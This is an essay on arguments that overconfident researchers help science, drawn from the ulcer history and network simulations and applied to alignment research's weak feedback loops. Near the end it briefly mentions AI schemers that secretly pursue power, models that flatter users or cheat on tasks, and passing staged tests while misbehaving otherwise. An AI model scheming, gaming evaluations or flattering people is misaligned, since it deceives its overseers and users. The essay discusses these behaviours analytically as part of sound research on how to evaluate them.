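# Weak feedback loops in alignment research and the case for useful overconfidence

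## The argument for useful overconfidence and four kinds of weak feedback

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as their builders and users intend. The field has no settled method. Some researchers examine the internal computations of existing models for signs of what drives their behaviour. Others put models in staged situations where misconduct would be easy and observe what they do. A smaller group works on the mathematics of idealised agents. An alignment agenda is a sustained line of research, like these, built on one idea of how to get the intended behaviour.

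Agendas compete for people and money, and their advocates disagree, often sharply, about which could succeed. Some advocates may well be more confident in their own agenda than the evidence justifies. Several philosophers of science have argued that a research community can do better when some of its members are overconfident, because they keep working on ideas that everyone else would abandon too soon. They made this argument about ordinary science, where evidence usually shows eventually who was right. Alignment researchers may not get such evidence. How well the argument applies to them depends on their feedback loops, the cycles of trying something, seeing how well it worked and changing course.

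### What counts as overconfidence

Overconfidence means giving a claim a higher probability than the evidence supports, or putting too narrow a range of doubt around an estimate. The second form is easier to see with an example. Two doctors have tried the same drug, one on 1,000 patients, of whom 600 recovered, and the other on 10, of whom 6 recovered. Both estimate its success rate at 60 percent. Each then treats ten more patients, and only two in each group recover. The first doctor's estimate falls only to 59.6 percent (602 of 1,010), while the second's falls to 40 percent (8 of 20).

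The first doctor has a justified strong prior, meaning a starting belief that takes much evidence to move. If the second doctor holds to 60 percent just as firmly after seeing only ten patients, that is overconfidence, even though 60 percent was a sensible guess. Claiming after ten patients that the drug works nine times in ten would be a more obvious kind of overconfidence. The two doctors react the same way to the disappointing group of ten, so an onlooker can tell them apart only by knowing what evidence each started with.

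Overconfidence differs from optimism, which is an expectation that things will go well and may rest on good grounds. Overconfidence can also be pessimistic. For example, someone who has read two papers on an agenda and puts its chance of failure at 99.9 percent is overconfident but not optimistic.

A researcher can persist with an agenda without believing it will succeed. She may give it one chance in twenty and still spend a decade on it, because success would be worth a great deal or because nobody else is trying. Philosophers use the word "pursuit" for working on an approach, whether or not one believes it will succeed. A company relies on an alignment agenda when it trains or deploys a system on the assumption that the agenda works. Reliance requires more confidence than pursuit, because a company that relies on a bad idea exposes other people to the consequences, while a researcher who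 pursues one mostly wastes her own time.

### The bacteria that nobody was looking for

The standard example of an idea dropped too soon comes from the history of peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the small intestine. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used this history to show how a scientific community can go wrong even when each member behaves sensibly.

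According to Zollman, two explanations of ulcers appeared at about the same time, in the 1870s: bacteria and excess acid. Both had some supporting evidence for decades. Several observers saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals, and from 1915 doctors found that antacids eased the symptoms. Then in 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in any of them and concluded that the earlier sightings had been contamination. Researchers abandoned the bacterial hypothesis and turned to the acid hypothesis. One holdout, the Greek doctor John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports very successfully, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

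Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Western Australia, saw them using a silver stain, which shows them well. Barry Marshall, then a trainee physician, joined him in 1981. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005), they studied biopsies from 100 patients and found the bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, in almost everyone who had an inflamed stomach or an ulcer.

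Acceptance took another decade. In *Barry J. Marshall*, the autobiographical essay that accompanied his Nobel Prize, Marshall recalls that in 1984 journals rejected most of his work, colleagues told him that the bacteria were contaminants or harmless, and he could not infect a laboratory animal. So he drank the bacteria himself. He became sicker than he had expected, and a biopsy showed them established in his damaged stomach lining. This was evidence that the bacteria could inflame a human stomach, but not yet that they caused ulcers. For that he needed patients, and at the end of the year he won funding for a double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which treatment, to see whether antibiotics could cure duodenal ulcers.

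In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health convened a panel to judge the evidence. The panel's report, *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), recommended antimicrobial drugs for every ulcer patient who carried the infection. Warren and Marshall shared the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Zollman thinks medicine wasted thirty years on an inferior treatment. He does not blame the researchers of the 1950s, who were relying on Palmer's large and apparently careful study. He thinks the community lacked transient diversity, a spread of approaches that lasts long enough to test them and ends once the better one is known. If more people had held firmly to the bacterial hypothesis, some of them might have doubted Palmer and run their own studies. Zollman supports this with computer simulations in which stubborn researchers sometimes improve a group's result.

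### The argument in five premises

The reasoning behind the ulcer story generalises, and it comes apart into five claims.

1. If everyone follows the approach that now looks best, the community may drop a good approach too early.
2. Overconfident researchers keep working on approaches that others would drop.
3. Their work yields evidence that tells good approaches from bad.
4. The community acts on that evidence before the choice matters.
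5. What the community loses in the meantime, it can recover.

Premises 1 and 2 show only that a community will have variety, which can also do harm. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) gives the example of doctors who harm their patients by continuing to explore the theory that cigarettes promote health. The argument that variety is beneficial depends on the remaining premises, which are all about feedback.

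Ulcer researchers fell into the trap in premise 1 because evidence about an approach comes mostly from the people working on it. Wu and O'Connor describe the general mechanism, which recurs across many models of scientific communities. Each researcher tests whichever approach she currently thinks best. If a run of misleading data makes the better approach look worse to everyone, they all stop testing it, and no new results come in that could expose the mistake. According to Zollman, this happened after 1954, when so few people were looking for bacteria in stomachs that hardly anyone was in a position to notice that Palmer had missed them.

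Marshall's case may support premise 2, but it is unclear whether he was overconfident or had earned his strong prior. He writes that many people called him a zealot. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, used the same word on Good Morning America and recalled that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia". Marshall's critics in 1984 had reason to call his conclusions premature, since he had a striking correlation but no animal model or controlled trial. Even ten years later, the NIH panel found it harder to establish that the bacterium caused ulcers than that it caused inflammation, partly because most infected people never develop an ulcer. But Marshall had watched patients with years of dangerous ulcer disease get well after two weeks of antibiotics and bismuth. He was probably more certain than he could justify to other people, though what he had seen may have justified his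 certainty.

The evidence for premise 3, when it came, was decisive. A decisive experiment is a test whose result is much more likely if an approach works than if it does not. Here the test was whether ulcers came back after the bacteria were killed. Killing the bacteria should stop ulcers from returning if the bacteria caused them, and should make no difference if the bacteria were harmless. Healing alone could not distinguish the two hypotheses, because both sides accepted that acid-suppressing drugs healed ulcers. The Nobel Assembly notes that ulcers healed by acid suppression frequently returned, whereas the NIH panel found that fewer than 10 percent came back within a year once doctors had eradicated the bacterium.

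People also changed their minds, as premise 4 requires. Marshall names three American critics who set out to disprove the hypothesis and quickly became leaders of research on it. The whole shift took about ten years, but there was no deadline. Doctors choose a treatment for each new patient, so the evidence of 1994 came in time for everyone who fell ill afterwards, though too late for the patients of 1984.

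Premise 5 holds for medicine as a whole but not for each patient. The NIH panel described a disease that affects as many as one in ten Americans during their lives, with relatively low mortality but a great deal of suffering and expense. The correction in 1994 came too late for someone who had died of a bleeding ulcer in 1970. But the error did not damage medicine's ability to correct it. The clinics and researchers were still there, patients were still arriving, and the harm stopped accumulating once doctors switched drugs. Premise 5 has to mean recovery in this limited sense, because hardly any medical mistake would meet a stricter standard.

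The case fits all five premises if one grants that Marshall was somewhat overconfident. But the premises did not all hold for Lykoudis, who is also part of the case. He had all the conviction that premise 2 requires, and apparently he had the cures too. But his results never reached other doctors in a form they would believe, and his persistence changed nothing outside his own practice.

Marshall's critics were certain too. He complains that people dismissed his results on the ground that they "simply could not be true". The certainty that keeps a minority idea alive will delay its acceptance if the majority is just as certain that it is wrong. So the argument works only if some researchers are hard to persuade and enough others change their minds when the evidence arrives.

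### Doubts about the history

Historians have since questioned parts of Zollman's account. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there was much bacterial research for Palmer's study to end. They gathered English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study appeared, and searched 162 of them for the relevant words. Acid came up in 145 papers, while only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and just one of those four discussed bacteria in any detail.

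If they are right, Palmer ended an idea that had already been nearly abandoned. They offer several reasons for its decline. Early bacteriologists had proposed the wrong microbes, and other laboratories could not reproduce their results. From 1943 surgeons could treat ulcers effectively by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Around the Second World War, doctors increasingly blamed stress. Many researchers by then also thought that ulcers had several causes, so they did not have to choose between acid and bacteria. The search leaves out work in other languages and starts too late to show when the decline began.

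Šešelja and Straßer raise a different objection in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, rejecting Zollman's verdict that everything in the 1950s was "done by the book". They say Palmer used hematoxylin and eosin, a stain that is excellent for showing the structure of tissue but a poor choice for finding these bacteria. (Zollman names a different one, the Gram stain.) Radomski and colleagues add that a 1940 paper, which Palmer cited, had already warned about the problem. Šešelja and Straßer argue that the hypothesis was still worth pursuing after 1954, and that a critical reader of the literature could have seen this.

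The ulcer case still supports premise 1, because doctors in the 1950s dropped the right idea, for whatever mix of reasons, and medicine went without it for decades. Its support for premise 2 is weaker. If an accurate view of Palmer's methods would have been reason enough to keep looking for bacteria, nobody had to be overconfident to do so. The case was also only indirect evidence for the value of overconfidence, since almost nobody argued overconfidently for bacteria during the thirty lost years, and Zollman's claim is about what would have happened if more people had.

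Radomski and colleagues also doubt that historians will find a replacement case in which the wide spread of misleading results, rather than dogmatism or bias, led scientists to give up a good hypothesis. The ulcer story is therefore more an illustration than proof. It is still a good illustration because the feedback was eventually so strong. Researchers had a cheap, repeatable test that they could run on willing patients, and it gave an answer within about a year. Most of the trouble for alignment research starts when one of those features is missing.

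### Four kinds of weak feedback

Feedback is scarce when few of the available tests are decisive. Suppose burglars break into one house in fifty each year, and a family fits a new lock. A year later, nobody has broken in. Even a perfect lock only raises the chance of that outcome from 98 percent to 100 percent, so the family has learned very little. Ten years without a break-in would not help much, since there was an 82 percent chance of that with the old lock. Scarce feedback threatens premise 3, the claim that persistent researchers produce evidence that distinguishes good approaches from bad. They may work hard and publish a lot without finding anything that refutes or vindicates their approaches, in which case the diversity they create has no reason to end.

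Misleading feedback, by contrast, can be plentiful and quick. A restaurant owner who knows the date of the next hygiene inspection can pass every time and run a filthy kitchen in between. The inspector wants to know the ground truth, the fact that a test is meant to reveal, which here is the state of the kitchen on an ordinary day. She has only a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. In alignment research, the ground truth is whether an AI system behaves as intended when it could do serious harm, and the proxies include its behaviour in staged tests. Misleading feedback also undermines premise 3, and more so than scarcity does, because the evidence now favours the wrong approach. A community that responds promptly to evidence, as in premise 4, will soon adopt that approach. Palmer's slides are an example of misleading feedback. A stain that hides the bacteria gives much the same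 clean slide whether or not they are present, and his readers took the clean slide as proof that they were absent.

Another kind of weak feedback is clear and correct but arrives late. A worker who picks a pension plan at 25 finds out at 65 whether it was a good one. Delay doesn't affect premise 3, but it makes premise 4, that the community acts on the evidence before the choice matters, less likely to hold. Ulcer doctors could tolerate a ten-year delay because they could always revise their choice. A company releases an AI system on a particular day, and what researchers discover afterward cannot inform that decision, though it may inform the next one.

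Finally, some feedback is too dangerous to obtain, even when a test would settle the question at once. A walker could find out whether a mushroom is deadly by eating it, but the mistake could be permanent. Marshall's experiment on himself was reckless, but he could treat the infection with antibiotics, and did. Wu and O'Connor mention nuclear bomb tests, which contaminate the surrounding land, as a case where trying out more possibilities may not be worth the knowledge gained. Permanent failures threaten premise 5, that the community can recover its losses. In alignment, the fear is about the first critical try, the first occasion on which an alignment failure would be irreversible.

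People who rightly refuse a test like that still want the answer, so they look for a safer substitute. The walker compares her mushroom with the pictures in a field guide, but some deadly species look very much like edible ones. When feedback is too dangerous to get, people therefore tend to end up with misleading feedback instead. An overconfident researcher in that position can collect favourable results from the substitute for years without getting the one result that could correct her.

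## How stubborn researchers can improve a group's result in Zollman's model

The ulcer story only illustrates the argument for useful overconfidence, and most of the evidence for that argument comes from simulations. Zollman built a model of a research community in which he could change how stubborn the researchers were while keeping everything else the same, which he could not do with the doctors of the 1950s.

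### Two slot machines

The simulated researchers face what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the slang name for a slot machine. A gambler can play two machines that pay out at different rates, but she doesn't know either rate. She can learn about a machine only by playing it. If she always plays the one that looks better, she may never find out that the other pays more. If she keeps dividing her coins equally, she will spend half of them on the worse machine.

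In Zollman's model, the machines stand for research methods, such as treating ulcers by reducing acid or by killing bacteria. Of the two methods, B succeeds with probability 0.500 and A with probability 0.499. Each round of the simulation has three steps.

1. Each researcher picks the method she currently thinks has the higher success rate and tries it 1,000 times.
2. She shares the number of successes with the people she is connected to.
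3. She revises her estimates, using her own results and whatever her contacts have shared with her.

After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether every researcher in the group favours B.

He calls researchers who follow the rule in step 1 myopic, because they never try a method they think is worse just to learn about it. He thinks real scientists behave roughly like this, because they win jobs, grants and prizes for present successes and can leave the exploring to colleagues, whose results are as informative as their own. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, an overview of the field, Zollman (2025) describes exploration as a kind of public good, because the individual gives something up to explore and the group benefits.

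Myopia makes underrating a method a much harder mistake to correct than overrating it. A researcher will use a method she overrates and find out she was wrong, but she won't use one she underrates. Zollman gives the example of someone working alone who believes that one method succeeds 25 percent of the time and another 75 percent. She is right about the second, but the first actually succeeds 80 percent of the time. Every experiment she runs confirms her opinion of the second method, so she never has a reason to try the first.

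Bad luck can put a whole group in her position. A and B are so similar that chance affects their results more than the difference between them does. If one researcher tries A 1,000 times and another tries B 1,000 times, A comes out ahead about 47 percent of the time.

### How firmly a researcher believes

Two people can hold the same estimate with different firmness, like the doctor who had treated 1,000 patients and the one who had treated 10. Zollman therefore represents a researcher's belief about each method by a beta distribution, a curve over success rates from 0 to 1 that is high where she thinks the true rate probably lies. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. They work like counts of the successes and failures she has already seen, although the computer makes up the starting counts. Her estimate of the success rate is α / (α + β). The larger α and β are, the narrower the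 curve is and the more certain she is of her estimate.

If she sees s successes in n trials, she adds s to α and the number of failures, n − s, to β. Her new estimate is then (α + s) / (α + β + n). This matches the result of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

Zollman compares three researchers who all start with an estimate of 0.5 and then see the same 8 successes in 12 trials. Their estimates rise to 0.60, 0.56 and 0.52. The starting tallies below reproduce his figures.

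| Starting tally (α and β) | After 8 successes and 4 failures | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 12 and 8 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| 10 and 10 | 18 and 14 | 18/32 = 0.56 |
| 50 and 50 | 58 and 54 | 58/112 = 0.52 |

All three follow the same rule, and none of them ignores any evidence. The last one changes her estimate least because she adds the 12 new trials to the 100 she started with. In this model, a stubborn researcher is one who starts with a large tally.

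A stubborn researcher will still change her mind if she sees enough data, and the amount she needs grows in proportion to her tally. Suppose she correctly estimates A's success rate at 0.499 but underrates B at 0.43, based on a tally of 3 successes and 4 failures. If results for B match its true rate exactly, about 493 trials will raise her estimate of B to 0.499, so one colleague's experiment of 1,000 trials is more than enough. If her tally for B is 3,000 successes and 4,000 failures, her estimate is still 0.43, but she needs about 493,000 trials, or 493 experiments.

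### Strong priors and shared results

Zollman arranged his researchers in three different networks. In the cycle, they form a ring, and each shares results only with her two neighbours. The wheel has one person at the hub whose results reach everybody. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results.

He started with weak priors, drawing each α and β at random between 0 and 4, so that a single experiment outweighs them. The cycle agreed on the better method most often, the wheel came next, and the complete network did worst. The size of the differences depends on how far apart the two success rates are, so Zollman attaches little weight to it, but the order stayed the same. He then tried every possible network of up to six researchers, and the ones with more connections again did worse on average. (The benefit appears only on hard problems, where the methods are difficult to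 tell apart.)

More information hurts these groups because everyone reacts to the same bad luck at once. If B has a poor run early, everyone in the complete network hears about it and may fall into the trap in premise 1. In the cycle, only two other people hear about it directly, and someone on the far side of the ring may keep using B long enough to show that it is better.

Zollman then made the priors stronger. He still drew α and β at random between zero and an upper limit, but he raised the limit so that fewer researchers began with small tallies. With a limit of 1,000, the results were much as before. At around 3,000, the three networks did about equally well, though slightly worse than the best network at either extreme. With limits up to 7,000, the order reversed, and the complete network did by far the best.

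The complete network improved because a run of bad results for B no longer made every researcher abandon it. Some stuck with B, and the others, who could all see their results, gradually came to favor it too. The diversity of opinion was transient, as Zollman thinks it should be.

The cycle's results got worse mostly because more of its groups were still divided when the simulation stopped, not because more of them agreed on the wrong method. Zollman counted a divided group as a failure, reasoning that 10,000 rounds of experiments is probably already an extreme amount of time.

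A more stubborn version of the researcher above shows how a cycle can run out of time. She starts with a tally for B of 1,000 successes and 6,000 failures, so she needs to see about 2.5 million trials before she switches to B. In a complete network of seven where the other six use B, she receives 6,000 results for B each round and switches after a little over 400 rounds. In a cycle where only one neighbour uses B, she receives 1,000 results a round and needs nearly 2,500 rounds. If her other neighbour is just as stubborn and hears about B from nobody else, he starts receiving results for B only after she switches.

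In this model, strong priors and limited communication can each help on their own, but they do harm together. Zollman suggests that, in the ulcer case, either a smaller readership for Palmer's study or more stubborn researchers might have helped, but with both, the argument over acid and bacteria might still be going on. Lykoudis was in something like this position, since he was stubborn and unpublished.

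### Adding confirmation bias

A researcher with a large starting tally is slow to respond to all evidence. People are usually stubborn more selectively. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and trust evidence that fits one's beliefs and to resist evidence that doesn't. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O’Connor, 2026) added a version of this bias to the model. The philosophers Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn had argued decades earlier that some dogmatism helps science by prolonging disagreements.

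Their simulated researchers work in groups of three to eleven on the same problem, comparing two options with success rates of 0.500 and 0.499 and running 1,000 trials per experiment. They start with weak priors and share all their results with everyone, the combination that did worst in Zollman's simulations. In a new step, a researcher who receives a colleague's result calculates λ, the probability of that exact result given what she already believes. She accepts the result with probability λ^t, where t measures the strength of her bias, and otherwise ignores it. If t is zero, she accepts everything. When λ is 0.1, she accepts the result 56 percent of the time if t is 0.25, and 32 percent of the time if t is 0.5. She always accepts her own results.

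Gabriel and O’Connor simulated 1,000 groups at each setting and found that as t rose from zero to 0.75, more groups settled on the better method, but they took longer to agree. When t was zero, all the groups agreed within 10,000 rounds. When t was 0.25 or 0.5, runs had to last 20,000 rounds for more than 99 percent of groups to agree. When t was 0.75, a few groups, under 5 percent, were still divided after 30,000 rounds. A group that has to act soon on a decent option might therefore do better with less intransigence, even though it would miss the best option more often.

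Despite the name "confirmation bias", the rule often makes researchers reject reports that match their expectations, because any exact count out of 1,000 is improbable, even the most expected one. A researcher who is quite sure that a method works half the time gives exactly 500 successes a probability of only 2.5 percent. If t is 0.5, she accepts that report just 16 percent of the time. She accepts a disappointing 470 about 6 percent of the time and an encouraging 530 no more often, so she resists both kinds of surprise. Since she ignores her colleagues most of the time, part of the benefit may be the one that Zollman had already got from sparse networks.

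The same bias still helped when each experiment had 10 trials instead of 1,000, but it tended to help less, which Gabriel and O'Connor had not expected. They explain that a small experiment has fewer possible outcomes, so each outcome is more probable and researchers reject fewer of them.

In all these simulations, researchers have some chance of accepting any result, so the group must agree eventually. Gabriel and O'Connor report that stronger bias can remove this guarantee. In another version of the model, researchers always reject results that seem too improbable. Some of those who prefer A then never accept the evidence that would change their minds, and the group can stay split permanently.

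A group can also split permanently because its members follow a rule that sounds sensible. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) studied simulated researchers who give less weight to results from colleagues who disagree with them. Anyone who trusts her own judgement has some reason to do this, because a colleague who reaches the same conclusions looks more competent. Groups in which everyone shared results always ended in agreement, right or wrong, until this rule was added. Lasting camps then formed, even though all the results were honest and everyone could see them. When the simulated researchers based their trust on several unrelated questions, those who disagreed about one tended to disagree about the others, and beliefs generally became less accurate.

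### From stubbornness to overconfidence

These models show that a group can gain from having members who are hard to persuade. That alone doesn't show that overconfidence is useful, since people can be hard to persuade for good reason.

Each researcher in Zollman's model starts with a tally of successes and failures that the computer assigns before anyone has done an experiment. The mathematics treats an assigned tally of 3,500 successes and 3,500 failures the same way as the results of 7,000 real trials. Many of the researchers are wildly overconfident. Someone who starts with 6,000 successes and 1,000 failures is nearly certain that a method succeeds about 86 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent. No honest run of 7,000 trials would realistically lead her to believe this.

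The group may not need its stubborn researchers to be overconfident. Suppose each of seven researchers had actually tried both methods 7,000 times in her own laboratory before the simulation began. Their strong priors would be justified, but they would probably still disagree, because the methods are so similar that a researcher with this much evidence has about a 45 percent chance of favouring the worse one. Their disagreements would be milder than those in Zollman's simulations and might not last as long. Still, separate experience can make people both stubborn and different from one another, and Zollman did not compare such groups with groups whose confidence was unjustified.

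Gabriel and O'Connor answer part of this objection. They point out that stubbornness is hard to prove irrational outside a simulation, because a person who rejects a study may have good reason to distrust its source. In their model every result is honest, so a researcher who rejects one because it surprised her is making a mistake. The group can still benefit, which shows that irrational stubbornness can be helpful, at least in principle.

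This does not yet show that overconfidence helps. A researcher who throws away most of her colleagues' results has a smaller tally than one who keeps them all, so she is less certain of her estimate. She may overrate her favourite method, but unlike Zollman's researchers, she is not too certain of her estimate.

The benefit also depends on stubborn people disagreeing with each other. If all seven researchers in a complete network start with a tally of 4,000 successes and 3,000 failures for A, and the reverse for B, they all use A. Their estimate of A settles near 0.499, while their estimate of B stays at 0.43 because nobody tries it. The same thing happens with tallies a thousand times smaller. Strong priors can preserve a group's initial disagreements, but they can't create any. Zollman's random draws provide plenty of disagreement at the start, whereas members of a real field may get their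 convictions from the same teachers and papers.

In his overview, Zollman lists "unreasonably" strong initial opinions as one of several ways to keep a group's approaches diverse, along with sparser networks, confirmation bias and making people ignore certain subcommunities. He warns that many of these have serious drawbacks, because they delay agreement and some are particularly likely to polarise a community. If several mechanisms produce the same diversity, overconfidence isn't necessarily the best one, and some researchers may persist without any false belief.

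There is less evidence from real people, and it supports the finding about sparse networks more than the one about strong priors. Zollman cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searched for good solutions among many possibilities and sometimes did better when members received less information. He adds that many of the field's large-scale predictions remain untested. Gabriel and O'Connor also leave open whether their result applies to real groups in any meaningful way.

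### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that persistent researchers produce evidence that distinguishes good approaches from bad ones (premise 3) and that the community can recover its losses (premise 5), so the simulations could not have tested either premise. Premise 4, that the evidence arrives before the choice matters, holds in the model only because the researchers have so much time.

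Every experiment in the model measures what it is supposed to measure. Results scatter around the method's true success rate, so chance can mislead a group for a while, but enough further trials of the neglected method would correct the error. In the model, Palmer's study would therefore be an unlucky sample. His actual mistake was worse, because a stain that hides bacteria in 1,000 patients will also hide them in 100,000. Researchers in the model also agree on what counts as a success and see each other's counts without error.

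The two success rates also stay the same from the first round to the last, so an old result never goes out of date. Zollman acknowledges that research often isn't like this. A theory may run out of applications, or one success may open up many more. He leaves such cases to future work.

Trials are plentiful in Zollman's model. Seven researchers who each run 1,000 trials a round for 10,000 rounds produce 70 million trials. Palmer's whole study had just over 1,000 patients, about as many trials as one researcher runs in one round. Strong priors do so well in the complete network partly because there is enough evidence to overcome them. The researcher who needs a little over 400 rounds to change her mind, even with six colleagues sending her results, would still be using the worse method if the work had to stop after 100 rounds.

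Finally, no mistake in the model does lasting harm. A failed trial means one missed success, and the researcher can try again in the next round with the same resources. Even someone who uses A, the worse method, for all 10,000 rounds can expect to lose only about 10,000 successes out of 5 million, or 0.2 percent. Zollman doesn't count that loss, because he measures success only by whether everyone favours the better method at the end. A group that finds the right answer in the last round scores as well as one that found it in the tenth, and no group can lose so much that it has to stop.

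## When decisive experiments are scarce

Zollman's simulated researchers can run enough trials to change even a very stubborn mind, but real researchers often can't. Scarce evidence strengthens the case for useful overconfidence because bad luck misleads a group more easily, so the group gains more from members who refuse to give up. But it also weakens the case, because those members will take longer to find out if they are wrong.

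### When bad luck can mislead a group

The gain is clearest in a study of the limits of Zollman's result about sparse networks. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran his simulations under a much wider range of conditions. They mostly used an earlier, simpler version of the model, in which everyone knows that method A works half the time but doesn't know whether method B is slightly better or slightly worse. They varied B's true success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the size of the group from 4 to 100, and the number of trials per round from one to several thousand. They ran at least 10,000 simulations at each setting, comparing the cycle, where researchers hear only from two neighbours, with the complete network.

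With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage was below two percentage points when B succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it had disappeared at 52.5 percent. The advantage grew with smaller batches of data and shrank with larger groups. With 100 researchers and B succeeding 50.1 percent of the time, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle found it in all of them, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Across most of the settings, the cycle was slower and no more accurate.

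So limiting communication helps only when learning is hard, that is, when there are few researchers, small batches of data or two nearly equal methods. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd that a group short of data would share less of it. They suggest that it would be better to have more stubborn or more exploratory researchers, who would keep testing both theories and still see all the results. Requiring more data before confirming or rejecting a theory would also help.

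These simulations did not include stubbornness, but they did include exploration, using a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers deliberately try the worse-looking option some of the time. The cycle did better when researchers explored 5 percent of the time, and the complete network did better at 35 percent. When individuals keep trying the alternatives themselves, the group no longer needs to withhold results from anyone. The differences between the networks also shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

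Part of this should also apply to stubborn researchers. Like a sparse network, a stubborn researcher helps keep the whole group from abandoning the better method after a run of bad results, so both should matter most when that is likely to happen. When evidence is plentiful, that risk is small, and a stubborn researcher merely takes longer than everyone else to change their mind.

The two approaches cause delay for different reasons, though. Adding researchers to a cycle slows it down because a change of mind has to pass through more people. In a complete network, a stubborn researcher is delayed by the total amount of evidence she needs, which she gets sooner if she has more colleagues.

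The simulations differ most from alignment research in the total amount of evidence available. An alignment agenda may get little, and if the evidence runs out, nobody can correct the stubborn researchers who were wrong.

### How many tests it takes to change a mind

An invented example shows both effects. Suppose an alignment agenda is either sound or unsound, and researchers have two tests, neither of them decisive. A sound agenda passes the strong test 75 percent of the time, and an unsound one passes it 25 percent of the time. For the weak test, the figures are 60 and 40 percent.

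A sound agenda will fail its first two tests about 6 percent of the time if the tests are strong (0.25 × 0.25) and 16 percent of the time if they are weak (0.4 × 0.4). A field that drops every agenda after two early failures will therefore lose more than twice as many sound ones if its tests are weak, which makes persistence more valuable in that field.

A researcher who knows that a test is weak will give its results less weight, even if she isn't overconfident. If she starts out 70 percent sure that the agenda is sound, two failures on the weak test lower her confidence to 51 percent, while two failures on the strong test would lower it to 21 percent. But 51 percent may not be enough to keep her on the agenda if a rival now looks better. If everyone in the field reasons as she does, they may all leave at once.

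Suppose the agenda is unsound and two researchers believe in it, one with 95 percent confidence and the other with 70 percent. How many tests will it take to lower each researcher's confidence to 20 percent?

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the agenda is sound divided by the probability that it isn't. Someone who is 95 percent sure has odds of 19 to 1, and someone who is 20 percent sure has odds of 1 to 4, so the more confident researcher's odds must fall by a factor of 76 to reach 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, each failure on the strong test divides her odds by 3 (0.75 / 0.25), and each pass multiplies them by 3. Four more failures than passes reduce her odds by a factor of 81, which is just enough. An unsound agenda fails three strong tests out of four, so eight tests will typically produce six failures and two passes.

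The weak test takes far longer. Each failure divides her odds by only 1.5, so she needs to see almost eleven more failures than passes. An unsound agenda fails the weak test 60 percent of the time, so five tests produce on average three failures and two passes, a difference of only one. At that rate she needs about 53 tests.

Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions and gives a general formula. Let p be the starting probability and r the final one. Let q be the chance that a sound agenda passes the test, and 1 − q the chance that an unsound one does. If the agenda is unsound, the average number of tests is roughly

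N ≈ [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(r / (1 − r))] / [(2q − 1) × ln(q / (1 − q))]

The numerator is how far the researcher's belief must fall, measured in log-odds, and the denominator is how far one test lowers it on average. Each failure lowers her belief by ln(q / (1 − q)), each pass raises it by the same amount, and failures outnumber passes by an average of 2q − 1 per test. A fall from 95 to 20 percent is 4.33 units. The strong test lowers her belief by 0.55 units on average and the weak test by 0.081.

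| Starting belief in an unsound agenda | Strong tests needed to reach 20% | Weak tests needed to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 8 | about 53 |
| 70% | about 4 | about 28 |

If the initial evidence justified 70 percent confidence, the overconfident researcher needs about four extra strong tests or 25 extra weak ones. The same overconfidence therefore takes up much more of a field's effort when its tests are weak.

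Luck can make the wait much longer. An unsound agenda has a 37 percent chance of passing at least half of its first ten weak tests, which would leave its supporters at least as confident as when they began. With ten strong tests, the chance is only 8 percent.

The formula also makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that each result is independent evidence, but a hundred runs of the same experiment share the same flaws and may be worth little more than one. The second is that the researcher knows how strong each test is, but an overconfident researcher may underestimate any test that her agenda fails.

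The seven researchers in Zollman's simulation could run 70 million trials between them. A single trial provides almost no information when the question is whether a method succeeds 50.0 or 49.9 percent of the time, and it takes more than two million trials to match eight strong tests. But all 70 million provide about as much information as 250 strong tests or 1,700 weak ones, enough to lower someone's confidence from 95 percent to 20 percent more than thirty times over.

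It is hard to imagine an alignment agenda getting anything like 250 strong, independent tests of whether it would work on a dangerous system. Ten would be enough, on average, for the 95 percent believer if they were strong. If they were weak, she would need more than fifty, and after the first ten, the rest would take more than twenty years at two tests a year.

### Which alignment questions have good tests

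Some alignment questions are much easier to test than others. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by whether people can check it by experiment, by formal methods such as mathematical proof, or only by thinking and arguing about it. He calls the last kind conceptual research. His categories depend on how people evaluate an idea, not on how they came up with it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it would count as empirical because physicists could test it.

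The easiest questions to test are those where researchers only want to raise or lower a number, such as how often a model flatters its users or cheats on a task. Most experiments also require someone to interpret the results and decide what to try next, as in biology or physics. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging this kind of work, and he puts a lot of alignment research in this category. Some experiments could still be very expensive. For example, if the standard first stage of training produced schemers, AI systems that secretly pursue power, researchers might have to repeat that stage many times in different ways to find a version that doesn't.

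Formal work gets feedback from proofs, which can settle whether a theorem follows from its assumptions but not whether a real AI system satisfies those assumptions.

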